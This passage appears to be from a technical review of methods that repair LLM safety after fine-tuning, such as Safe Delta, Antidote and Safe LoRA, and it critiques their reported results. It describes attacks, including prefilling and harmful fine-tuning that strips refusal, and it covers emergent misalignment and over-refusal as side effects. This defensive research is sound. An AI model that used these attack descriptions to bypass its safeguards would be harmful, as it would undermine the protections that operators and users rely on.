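The size of the update may explain this. Training on a few hundred examples takes few steps, so it probably changes the weights only a little. If the estimated safety loss grows with the square of the update, the total may stay under the limit, and Safe Delta would keep nearly all of the update. Adding a task means more training and a larger update, which would push the total over the limit and cause Safe Delta to delete much more. The Qwen results fit this explanation less well, because Safe Delta did best there on the smallest of the purely harmful datasets.

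Measuring curvature at θ0 could add to the problem. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training lowered the largest curvature on safety data by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. An aligned model can therefore look insensitive to small updates and still stop refusing after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

The near-perfect safety rates on mixed data also don't, by themselves, show that the deletions were carefully selected. Deleting almost the whole update would produce similar rates, but it would also remove the task skill.

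The failures on purely harmful data matter more to the company, which doesn't know which customers are malicious, than to the customer, who has no legitimate skill to lose. *TRACE* proposes a patch, trained in advance on simulated damage, that brought these models' safety rate to at least 94% in all twelve cases.

### Curvature-aware restoration

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the fine-tuned model and take a step that makes harmful text less likely. They measure curvature on task data so that the step does little damage to task performance.

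The step follows from the expansion used throughout this theory. Let g be the gradient of the harmful-text loss at θ1, and let H be the Hessian of the task loss.

1. A small edit d raises the loss on harmful text by about gᵀd.
2. Fine-tuning has just minimised the task loss, so the same edit raises that loss by about ½ dᵀHd.
3. Maximising gᵀd for a fixed task cost, with a Lagrange multiplier μ, gives g = μHd.

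The best direction is therefore

d ∝ H⁻¹g.

This formula is Optimal Brain Surgeon's H⁻¹e_q with the slope g in place of e_q, which selects a single weight. In the two-weight example with g = (1, 0), it gives a step along (1, −0.9) that raises the harmful loss by 1 and the task loss by 0.095. Moving only the first weight to get the same rise in harmful loss raises the task loss by 0.5.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible at this scale. In their preprint, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) work only with the LoRA parameters and use L-BFGS, a standard technique that estimates the inverse Hessian from how gradients change over a few steps. They report that about ten steps were enough. They compute g from 50 harmful prompts and repeat the whole procedure three times. The preprint's pseudocode gives the step a minus sign, which would lower the harmful loss. This is presumably a mistake, since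 the main text has the sign that the derivation requires.

They tested the method on three models fine-tuned with LoRA on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to 382 prompts and the loss on Dolly, where lower is better.

| Model | Harmful: aligned, fine-tuned, repaired | Dolly loss: aligned, fine-tuned, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4, 25.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 1.2, 1.3 |
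| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0, 24.7, 1.5 | 3.6, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0, 21.4, 0.0 | 2.5, 1.1, 1.3 |

The repair removed over 90% of the added harm in every model and kept most of the task improvement. It worked less well after full fine-tuning, where harmful responses fell by 57% to 75%.

It also worked less well against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the aligned model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair, which restored only about half of the lost resistance.

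#### How much of the repair is simple shrinkage?

Each iteration takes the step H⁻¹g and also subtracts λ times the LoRA parameters, a form of regularisation meant to prevent overcorrection. This subtraction shrinks the whole update towards zero, partially deleting it. If λ started at 0.05 and fell by 5% per iteration, the subtraction would remove about a quarter of the update in three iterations, without using any information about harm.

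Other measurements are consistent with a partial return to the aligned model. Fine-tuning had lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.4% to 60.2%, and the repair raised it to 75.1%. In the preprint, Bach and colleagues also compared the aligned and repaired Qwen models' losses on individual Dolly examples, and found that the correlation rose from 0.014 to about 0.46 over the three iterations. They fairly call this functional recovery, but a smaller update would produce the same change.

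How much this matters depends on λ. Two runs, one with only the shrinkage and one with only the step, would separate the two effects with little compute.

### The correlation on harmful content

The method relies on a correlation between losses on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues computed the losses of the aligned and fine-tuned models on each of 330 harmful prompts, then correlated the two lists. Across three models, the correlation was at least 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On harmless datasets, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The preprint covered six models with LoRA, including Mistral (0.771) and Gemma 2 (0.799), so its lower bound for harmful content was 0.77.

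They conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact and moves it to less influential regions of the parameter space. The correlation is weak support for this because it is unaffected by any change that applies equally to all prompts. If fine-tuning made every harmful text more likely by the same factor, the correlation would be exactly 1. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.994, yet fine-tuning raised its harmful responses from 0% to 24.7% in the main experiment.

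A high correlation might also reflect the wording of the prompts. The loss adds up how improbable the model rates each word in a sequence. If the sequences consist mainly of the harmful requests themselves, an oddly worded request will have a high loss in both models whether or not either would refuse it. Bach and colleagues argue that the low correlations on other unfamiliar data rule out a simple effect of unfamiliarity. This is reasonable, but those datasets also differ in length, format and how much the losses vary between examples, all of which affect a correlation.

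For their second piece of evidence, they compared the curvature of Llama-3-8B's loss before and after fine-tuning. They moved the model along two directions in weight space and plotted the loss over a 20-by-20 grid. The curvature patterns differed by 1.46% on harmful content and 20.37% on general text. In a LoRA run, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%.

This result is compatible with the 11.2-fold rise in safety curvature that Guo and colleagues measured in the final layer, though the two seem to conflict. The grid measure is also a correlation, so if all the curvature on the grid grew 11-fold, the measured difference would be zero. The grid also covers only two directions out of billions. A change of scale matters a great deal for a repair, since it changes how much each update reduces safety.

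### Expected Safety Impact: a score based on the slope

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, rank weights using the slope alone. They define safety as the average probability that a judge model assigns to "safe" for the model's answers to harmful requests. A first-order expansion then gives the change in safety as the slope times the change in each weight. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

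ESI_i = |σ_i · ∂(safety)/∂θ_i|,

where σ_i is a standard deviation that stands in for how far the weight is likely to move.

An answer is a series of discrete words, so its safety has no ordinary derivative with respect to the weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues make the whole calculation differentiable by replacing each word with a smooth mixture of possible words and passing that mixture to the judge.

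The score clearly finds weights that matter for safety. In a test on Llama-3-8B, adding Gaussian noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights raised the rate of successful attacks on a standard benchmark from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise on a random 1% raised it to 15.6%, and noise on weights chosen by the best competing score raised it to 37.6%.

But the noise must have harmed safety largely through curvature or higher-order terms, rather than slope. Gaussian noise normally averages zero, so to first order it should improve safety about as often as it worsens it, yet safety fell in all four models in the main comparison. ESI probably works because weights with large slopes also tend to have high curvature. Fisher information relies on the same link.

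ESI could become a repair score if σ_i were replaced with the actual deletion, −Δ_i, and the sign were kept. It would then predict which deletions help and which hurt. ESI currently takes an absolute value, so it can be used to find where to intervene but not in which direction.

Qi, Wu and colleagues use it for prevention instead. When they fine-tuned only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights in Llama-3-8B on maths, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, and the attack success rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.6%. Fine-tuning a random 10% gave nearly the same accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 26.1%.

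### Does the starting point of the expansion matter?

Prediction 1 concerns an expansion around the fine-tuned model θ1, where the safety loss has a slope. These four studies make different choices:

| Work | Where it expands | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Delta | θ0 is the natural reading | Estimated safety cost of kept updates |
| Guo and colleagues | θ0 | Curvature of the safety loss |
| Expected Safety Impact | Whichever model it scores (θ0 when used for prevention) | Size of the safety slope |
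| Curvature-aware restoration | θ1 | Slope of the harmful loss, curvature of the task loss |

Safe Delta's place in the table is inferred from its aim, which is to limit the safety loss caused by the updates it keeps. This aim implies treating the aligned model as the reference and measuring the safety loss from moving away from it.

Guo and colleagues can leave out the slope legitimately, because their loss has its minimum at θ0 by construction. Their expansion also yields a lower bound on the damage,

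½ λ ‖PΔ‖² − C‖Δ‖³,

where PΔ is the part of the update that lies in the sharpest safety directions, λ is the smallest curvature among those directions, and C is a constant that covers the higher-order terms. The bound says something only for small updates. With λ = C = 1 and an update lying entirely in the sharp directions, it is positive up to a length of 0.5 and useless beyond that.

If curvature were the same everywhere, the starting point wouldn't matter. Keeping only the updates in R produces the weights θ0 + Δ_R, whether one adds R to the aligned model or deletes the other updates from the fine-tuned one. Either expansion would predict a remaining loss of ½ Δ_Rᵀ K Δ_R, provided the expansion from θ1 includes the slope. In practice, the starting point matters because curvature changes during fine-tuning.

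A gradient measured before fine-tuning poorly predicts how much the fine-tuning will damage safety. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled a gradient from harmful training data. After training on them, three Llama variants still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% to 54.6% of harmful requests, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% after training on random examples. With a second way of picking examples, one variant gave more unsafe answers than it did after training on random ones.

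These studies therefore provide mild evidence for Prediction 1. Curvature-aware restoration uses the slope at θ1 and works well, as the prediction implies. Safe Delta, which probably expands around θ0, fails on several purely harmful fine-tunes. But the first result comes from light damage with LoRA and the second from heavy damage with full fine-tuning, so the expansion point is only one of many differences. Also, none of the four makes the mistake described in Prediction 1, which is to use curvature at θ1 and ignore the slope.

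A direct test would take one fine-tuned model and delete the same number of updates using each of three scores: curvature at θ0, curvature at θ1, and curvature combined with slope at θ1. Prediction 1 implies that the third score should clearly beat the second. The first could do well after a short fine-tune and worse after a long one.

### Retraining on a few safety examples

A simple alternative to all these methods is to train the damaged model briefly on refusals. Guo and colleagues used 50 safety examples to restore refusal after training on 5,000 harmless ones. With their batch size of 8 and five passes over the data, that is about 35 training steps.

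The repairs usually did little harm to other abilities. MMLU scores rose by 0.4 to 4.3 points across eight repaired models. Apart from the two large drops on BoolQ, no score on the three general tests fell by much more than three points. Guo and colleagues did not include over-refusal among these tests, though training only on refusals is an obvious way to cause it.

OneShot, from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), trains the model on a single safety example. According to *SLDR* (2026), it chooses that example by bilevel optimisation, in which an outer search looks for the example that works best after an inner step has trained on it. In *TRACE*'s tests, one example fully repaired Llama after it had been trained on 100 harmful examples, got it to 67% safe responses after 500, and did almost nothing after 1,000. On Qwen, safe responses never rose above 53%. One example is too few after heavy or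 mixed training, though 50 might do better.

Deletion is not clearly faster. *TRACE* reports that OneShot adds roughly 10 seconds per customer, while Safe Delta and similar methods add between 10 and 100 seconds. Curvature-aware restoration takes about seven minutes per iteration, nearly all of it spent estimating curvature.

The better argument for deletion is that it can restore general abilities as well as refusal. One of Guo and colleagues' Llama models scored 63.1% on MMLU before fine-tuning and 27.6% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on safety examples restored its refusals but left MMLU at 28.1%. Returning weights to their aligned values could at least partly restore both refusal and general abilities, because the aligned model had both. A fair comparison would therefore report general abilities as well as refusal and task skill. It would also give the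 retraining baseline 50 examples instead of one.

### Is refusal displaced or erased?

People often take the speed of retraining as a sign that refusal survives fine-tuning and only needs reconnecting. Guo and colleagues offer more direct evidence that something that favours refusal remains but is outweighed. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer into scores for the words that could start its answer. In the damaged model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

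Without a control, fast recovery is weaker evidence that refusal survived fine-tuning, because a model that never had safety training may also learn to refuse quickly. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained 1% of the weights of the untuned Llama-3-8B base model on safety data for 100 steps, and the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Repairing a lightly damaged model took only about ten steps, so some refusal probably survives a short, harmless fine-tune. But the models, the data and the number of trained weights all differ, and the gap in steps is small enough that quick relearning could account for much of the recovery.

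The case is even weaker after training on harmful examples, where OneShot could fail either because the training erased refusal or because the repair was too small. One could train a base model, a harmlessly fine-tuned model and a harmfully fine-tuned one on the same 50 safety examples, then count the steps each needs to start refusing. This would show how much refusal each had kept.

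## Antidote: setting harmful weights to zero, and whether the behaviour returns

IRR and Safe Delta return selected weights to their values in the aligned model. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) instead sets selected weights to zero, as classical pruning does, and leaves the rest unchanged. The method is intended for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Huang and colleagues found that defences applied before or during fine-tuning often fail when the training uses a large learning rate or many passes over the data. A repair applied after fine-tuning doesn't depend on those settings.

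### How Antidote chooses weights

By default, Antidote runs 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model. It gives each weight its Wanda score, the size of the weight times the size of its input, and sets the highest-scoring share of weights to zero. It uses no task data and doesn't adjust the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The repair takes two or three minutes.

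Antidote deletes the weights with the highest Wanda scores, whereas ordinary Wanda pruning deletes those with the lowest. Deleting the highest-scoring weights changes each layer's output on harmful text a great deal. But the score has no sign, so a weight that pushes the model towards refusing a harmful request can score as high as one that pushes it towards complying. By Prediction 1, a repair needs to distinguish between the two.

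The score also depends on the whole weight instead of the fine-tuning update. Suppose two weights have inputs of the same size, and fine-tuning moved one from 0.50 to 0.53 and the other from 0.02 to 0.10. Antidote scores the first weight about five times as high, although the second changed more. Antidote can also zero a weight that fine-tuning did not change.

Zeroing a weight removes both the fine-tuning update and the value the weight had in the aligned model. For the weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53, the aligned value makes up about 94% of what zeroing removes. Zeroing can therefore destroy abilities that fine-tuning had left intact, which makes Prediction 3 more serious for Antidote than for IRR.

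### Harmful scores and task accuracy

In a preprint, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 other examples, a varying share of them harmful. The first table uses SST2, a task in which the model classifies sentences as positive or negative. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests for which an automatic judge flagged the model's answer.

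| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score | With Antidote | SST2 accuracy (%) | With Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3 | 52.9 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 61.2 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 79.0 | 61.2 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 80.2 | 64.5 | 93.7 | 91.7 |

Antidote lowered the score by 15 to 18 points whenever the data contained harmful examples, and did nothing when they didn't.

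The aligned model was probably not very safe even before fine-tuning. Its harmful score was probably close to 52.8, the score after a run with a learning rate so small that the model learned almost no maths. On this estimate, Antidote undid a little over half of the damage in the run with 20% harmful data. The repaired model still gave flagged answers to almost two-thirds of the requests.

Huang and colleagues varied the training settings on GSM8K, the school maths test, with 20% harmful data.

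| Learning rate and passes over the data | Harmful score | With Antidote | GSM8K accuracy (%) | With Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001, 20 passes | 52.8 | 53.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.000001, 20 passes | 70.3 | 61.8 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.00001, 20 passes | 80.1 | 65.6 | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.0001, 20 passes | 77.8 | 65.3 | 21.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.001, 20 passes | 79.8 | 68.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 |
| 0.0001, 1 pass | 76.5 | 61.5 | 21.0 | 13.6 |
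| 0.0001, 40 passes | 78.7 | 63.6 | 24.6 | 13.9 |

These results support the claim that Antidote is fairly insensitive to how the model was fine-tuned. At the highest learning rate, Lisa and LDIFS, two defences that act during fine-tuning, left harmful scores of 77.3 and 78.5, barely better than no defence.

Antidote reduces maths accuracy much more than the preprint's text suggests. The average loss across the learning rates is 0.38 points in the text, but 3.46 points when calculated from the scores in the table, which is a fifth of the model's accuracy. After 40 passes, Antidote removed over two-fifths of the model's accuracy. This kind of damage doesn't show up on SST2 because the model only has to answer with one word, whereas a maths problem needs a chain of correct steps. Huang and colleagues tested each model on the task it had just learned, so losses in other abilities could be larger.

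The share of weights zeroed controls the trade-off between reducing harmfulness and preserving accuracy. On SST2, zeroing 1% of weights lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 73.6, and zeroing 10% lowered it to 64.6. Zeroing 25% lowered it to 57.0, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 80%. (The preprint gives 20% as the usual share for SST2, but its main results match those for 10%.) No small share brought the model close to its estimated starting point, so the harmful change was not concentrated in the few weights with the highest scores. Under Prediction 5, deleting a small fixed share of weights could therefore repair only part of the damage.

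### Are the zeroed weights specifically harmful?

Two further experiments suggest that most of them are not. Huang and colleagues recomputed the Wanda scores on the customer's task data with all harmful examples removed. Across four proportions of harmful examples in the training data, the harmful score after the repair averaged 68.5, compared with 67.4 when they computed the Wanda scores on harmful text. Without the repair, the harmful score averaged about 79 in the main SST2 runs.

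Antidote also varied the number of harmful examples used for scoring. With none, a weight's score depends only on its size, and zeroing the largest weights gave a harmful score of 72.1. With 5,000 examples, the harmful score was 69.4. Most of Antidote's benefit therefore seems to come from zeroing large weights, whether or not they have much to do with harm.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's internal activations on safety data from those of the aligned model. Antidote brought them closer again, whereas general damage would normally push them further away. This is evidence against the possibility that Antidote reduces harmful answers mainly by damaging the model.

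One possible explanation is that the mask covered only the LoRA matrices, although the published formula doesn't specify whether it did. Zeroing entries in those matrices would shrink the update without changing the original weights, so the method would be closer to deleting updates than its description suggests. A control that zeroed random weights of the same sizes would show how much the choice of weights matters.

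### Zeroing one weight in 100,000

Zeroing can be more selective with a better score for choosing weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama, that is at most about 80,000 of 8 billion weights. They were studying how models produce harmful answers, and they used aligned models without further fine-tuning.

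Their score is a slope. Let L be −log p(harmful answer | harmful request). To first order, zeroing a weight W changes L by

−W · ∂L/∂W.

A positive value means that zeroing the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues select the weights with the largest positive values, then exclude any that also matter for ordinary instructions. When they measure how much a weight matters for ordinary instructions, they ignore the sign, because a large effect in either direction could damage an ability.

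#### The sign of the slope

In another experiment they zeroed the weights at the opposite end of the same ranking, which the formula predicts will make harmful answers more likely. Llama refused 85% of harmful requests before either edit, 99% after they zeroed the weights that support harmful answers, and 6% after they zeroed the weights that suppress them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 100%, 100% and 4%.

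This is the best evidence so far for Prediction 1. Fisher information could not separate the two groups of weights, yet zeroing one group had the opposite effect to zeroing the other. However, the experiment used the aligned model, and the slope could be different at a fine-tuned model.

#### Effects on harm and ability

The table compares two of the models before and after zeroing. For the first row, Orgad and colleagues used the prefilling attack, and an automatic judge scored the result from 0 to 1.

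| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: before, after | Qwen2.5-14B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness with prefilling | 0.55, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.00 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68%, 64% | 69%, 65% |
| Average on reasoning and language tests | 63%, 58% | 66%, 62% |
| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | 50%, 100% | 1%, 99% |
| Quality of that explanation with prefilling (1 to 5) | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |
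| Refuses harmless financial questions | 2.3%, 70.1% | 0%, 1.4% |

General ability fell slightly and harmful output fell sharply. The choice of weights mattered, because zeroing random weights of similar sizes in the same matrices changed neither. Zeroing the next group in the ranking reduced harmful output less.

The reduction was smaller when Orgad and colleagues combined prefilling with a second attack that removes the model's ability to refuse, and used requests from a separate collection. Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After editing, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.13, while the larger one scored 0.46 and still gave many useful answers to harmful requests.

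The last row shows severe over-refusal in Llama, which declined 70% of harmless questions about money. Qwen2.5-14B usually answered, but it apologised first in 73% of cases. Ordinary ability tests would not reveal these problems. Orgad and colleagues had removed safety-related prompts from the instructions they used to decide which weights to spare, so nothing protected the models' answers to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Prediction 3 describes this kind of loss.

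#### The knowledge remains

The edited models mostly refused to explain why a request was harmful, but when Orgad and colleagues supplied the first words of an explanation, they completed it reasonably well. The edit had therefore made harmful answers harder to produce without erasing what the models knew about harm. Some of that understanding did suffer, as Llama wrongly judged harmless requests to be harmful 32% of the time, up from 2%.

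#### Why Antidote did worse

Antidote zeroed a share of the weights thousands of times larger than Orgad and colleagues did, yet reduced harmful answers by much less. One likely reason is its unsigned score, and another may be how its models learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues repeated their experiment on published versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. After supervised training on example answers, zeroing weights cut harmful output by only 38.5% when refusal was disabled and the loss in trivia accuracy was capped at ten points. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, the cut was 94.1%.

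Huang and colleagues aligned their models with supervised examples alone. In such models, the weights that produce harmful answers may overlap more with those the model needs for everything else. But OLMo's later versions also had more training of every kind, so the preference training may not be the cause.

The selected weights were few but spread widely through the model. In Llama, zeroing only those in the best block of eight consecutive layers, a quarter of the model, left harmfulness at 0.61. A repair that edits only a few layers can therefore fail to remove harmful behaviour, even when that behaviour depends on a tiny share of the weights.

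### Compensation as one-step retraining

Both Antidote and Orgad et al. leave the remaining weights unchanged. If those weights can change, they may make up for the zeroed ones. Compensation calculates their new values with a formula and retraining adjusts them gradually, but on a quadratic loss both arrive at the same values.

Suppose a method zeroes the weights w_U of a network at the minimum of its task loss and lets the kept weights change by c. The slope of the loss with respect to c is

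H_RR c − H_RU w_U.

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of this slope from c. It stops when the slope is zero, which happens at

c = H_RR⁻¹ H_RU w_U.

This is the Optimal Brain Surgeon compensation. In the two-weight example, changing the first weight from 1 to zero should raise the second by 0.9, which the compensation does in one step. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 approaches 0.9 gradually, with the total increase reaching 0.45 after one step, 0.675 after two and 0.788 after three.

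The match is exact only if both methods use the same loss and data and the zeroed weights stay at zero. Real retraining usually breaks these conditions because its loss is far from quadratic, it often trains on new answers, and the zeroed weights may become nonzero again. Retraining can therefore show whether other weights are able to replace a removed function, but even if they can, compensation might not make them do so.

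### An early experiment on relearning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, zeroed the top half and retrained each model on the same task. As a control, they zeroed a random half of the neurons in one model, DistilGPT2. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct.

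| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | Two epochs of retraining | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilBERT, place-name half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |

The most striking result was in DistilBERT, where zeroing almost eliminated the ability and two passes over the training data restored nearly all of it. Lo and colleagues found that neurons in earlier layers, which often already responded to similar words, took over much of the function.

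The random control makes the DistilGPT2 result harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did far more damage than removing those supposedly devoted to place names, so the ranking had not found the neurons that mattered most for the task. Recovery after two epochs was slower in the control, but that model had much more to recover. DistilGPT2 also finished above its starting score in both cases, so part of its apparent recovery was further learning.

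These models are tiny by current standards, and the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names. The experiment shows that a network can relearn a removed ability by training on it directly, which is much easier than recovering it from unrelated data.

### Does harmful output return?

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned their edited models on a small number of harmful examples. This largely restored harmful answers, which is further evidence that the knowledge had survived. The recovery was incomplete, because some answers looked like harmful replies but lacked usable content. A second judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, tended to score the edited models lower than the unedited ones.

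They then fine-tuned other copies for one epoch on the harmless instructions in Dolly. The table gives harmfulness scores without any attack.

| Model | Unedited: before and after Dolly | With weights zeroed: before and after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026, 0.300 | 0.004, 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088, 0.204 | 0.011, 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095, 0.224 | 0.013, 0.153 |

Zeroing weights protected Llama well. In Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered initial harmfulness but did not slow the later increase, which was 0.140 in the edited model and 0.129 in the unedited one. Training on harmless data was enough to bring back harmful output, at a higher level than in the original model.

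A removed function does not always return, even under training that would normally create it. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area, such as medicine, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues used one fine-tuned copy to find weights that contribute to bad medical advice, zeroed those weights in the original model, and fine-tuned it on the same kind of data. The edited model learned to give bad medical advice about as well as an unedited one, but its harmful behaviour spread less to other subjects. The same happened with bad financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

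Bad medical advice came back more than harmful answers about other subjects. This may be because the medical training examples directly reward only the bad medical advice, so the model learns a new way to produce it.

### Retraining data and calibration data

Prediction 2 concerns compensation fitted to task data that contain no harmful requests. Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the ability they had removed, as did Orgad and colleagues when they used harmful examples. Those results show that the remaining weights can support the behaviour again, but not that fitting them to task data would make them do so.

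The Dolly runs are closer to compensation because the data were harmless. But training on Dolly made the unedited models more harmful too, so at least part of the rise in harmfulness in the edited models may be the usual weakening of refusal. The runs also used LoRA, which can move the zeroed weights away from zero, whereas compensation keeps them fixed. Compensation would probably also change the model less, because it is meant to preserve existing outputs, while training on Dolly teaches new answers.

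Retraining therefore makes Prediction 2 more plausible but hardly tests it. IRR remains the closer test, and its jailbreak safety fell by at most about three points when Wu and colleagues used far more calibration data. A better test would start from Orgad and colleagues' edited models, compensate on harmless text while holding the zeroed weights at zero, and measure harmful output with refusal disabled. Any increase in harmful output would have to come from the weights that compensation changed, not from weakened refusal.

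## Safe LoRA: projecting updates onto a safety subspace

IRR, Safe Delta and Antidote choose weights one at a time. If the harmful change lies along a few directions that each involve many weights, a repair could remove those directions instead. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with one matrix multiplication per layer, using no data and no further training.

### How the projection works

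The method needs an aligned model and an unaligned one, usually the base model that the developer released before instruction and safety training. For each weight matrix, Hsu and colleagues take the difference

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

They assume that the columns of V span a "safety subspace", the output directions that matter for alignment. The part of a fine-tuning update that lies inside this subspace is PΔ, where

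P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

For each layer, Safe LoRA computes the cosine similarity between the update Δ and its projection PΔ, and replaces Δ with PΔ if the similarity is below a threshold. If P is an exact projection, the squared similarity is the share of the update's squared norm that lies inside the subspace, so a threshold of 0.35 changes only layers where that share is less than about 12%.

With the exact formula, the projection changes nothing if V is square and has full rank, because V's columns then span every direction and P is the identity matrix. But the exact version repaired a model in one of Hsu and colleagues' tests, so presumably either V had less than full rank or rounding errors in the inverse affected the result.

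In most experiments they use a substitute that is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is not a projection, because it also rescales. It multiplies each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's strength in that direction. If V has strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 in two directions, C keeps 28% of the update along the first and 3% along the second, while an exact projection would keep both in full. Doubling V would double both percentages without changing the subspace. Some of Safe LoRA's effect may therefore be plain shrinkage.

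### What the theory says about it

The edit is δ = −(I − P)Δ with no compensation, so Safe LoRA avoids the failure described in Prediction 2. The price is that nothing protects the task. On task inputs X the edit changes the layer's output by a squared error of

‖(I − P)ΔX‖²,

which a few task examples would be enough to estimate, but Safe LoRA doesn't use any. A deleted direction may carry most of the new skill or none of it.

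A subspace also contains the opposite of every direction in it, which matters for Prediction 1. Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer by −½V, undoing half of its alignment training. This update lies entirely inside the subspace, so its similarity to its own exact projection is 1 and the method keeps all of it. Safe LoRA can work only if harmful updates mostly point outside the subspace. *AsFT* (2025) supports this assumption, reporting that harmful updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 to the alignment direction, compared with 0.001 for random directions. But useful updates might be just as far from the alignment direction, in which case projection would delete them too.

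V also mixes safety with everything else the model learns in alignment training, which is why Bhardwaj and colleagues built RESTA's safety vector differently. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the base model with one they had made unsafe through harmful training, the results were almost the same. Either the mixture does little harm or the exact choice of subspace matters little.

### The original results

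Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Task scores in the first two rows range from 1 to 10. In the other rows, they are percentages of word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers (%): aligned, fine-tuned, repaired | Task score: aligned, fine-tuned, repaired |
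|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.03, 95.76, 3.03 | 6.31, 4.54, 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.03, 86.67, 6.67 | 6.31, 5.06, 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries + 100 harmful | 3.03, 45.45, 8.79 | 34.00, 50.66, 49.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries + 100 harmful | 6.36, 20.61, 10.30 | 28.66, 49.37, 49.04 |
| Gemma, summaries + 100 harmful | 2.12, 93.33, 32.42 | 32.38, 49.95, 46.49 |

In the first row, Hsu and colleagues changed every layer, and the repaired model matches the aligned one almost exactly on both measures. Deleting the whole update would do the same, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

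The summary rows are better evidence, because the repaired models kept most of a skill that the aligned models lacked. For Llama-2, the repair changed only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. As the harmful share of the data rose from 10% to 30% and then 50%, the number of changed matrices rose from 7 to 18 and then 34. This fits Prediction 5, since no single number of changes would have suited all three fine-tunes.

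The method also depends on how well aligned the original model was. Llama-3 needed changes to about 35% of its layers, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to weaker alignment. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports poor results when Mistral-7B-Instruct supplied the aligned weights, and used Zephyr-7B instead.

### Coarser and gentler variants

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) drops the projection and deletes the entire update in the ten layers where Δ lies furthest from PΔ. It ranks the layers with a new distance measure, E-DIEM, which subtracts the average distance and divides by the spread. Both are the same for every layer of a given model, so the ranking should be identical to one based on ordinary distance.

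They also tried keeping the projected part of the update in those ten layers instead of deleting all of it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse after fine-tuning on summaries mixed with harmful examples.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Ten layers projected | Ten layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.32 | 8.57 | 6.73 | 6.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.52 | 9.37 | 6.23 | 5.73 |
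| Llama-3-8B | 23.52 | 9.40 | 9.07 | 8.85 |
| Gemma-7B | 70.46 | 33.56 | 29.65 | 25.64 |

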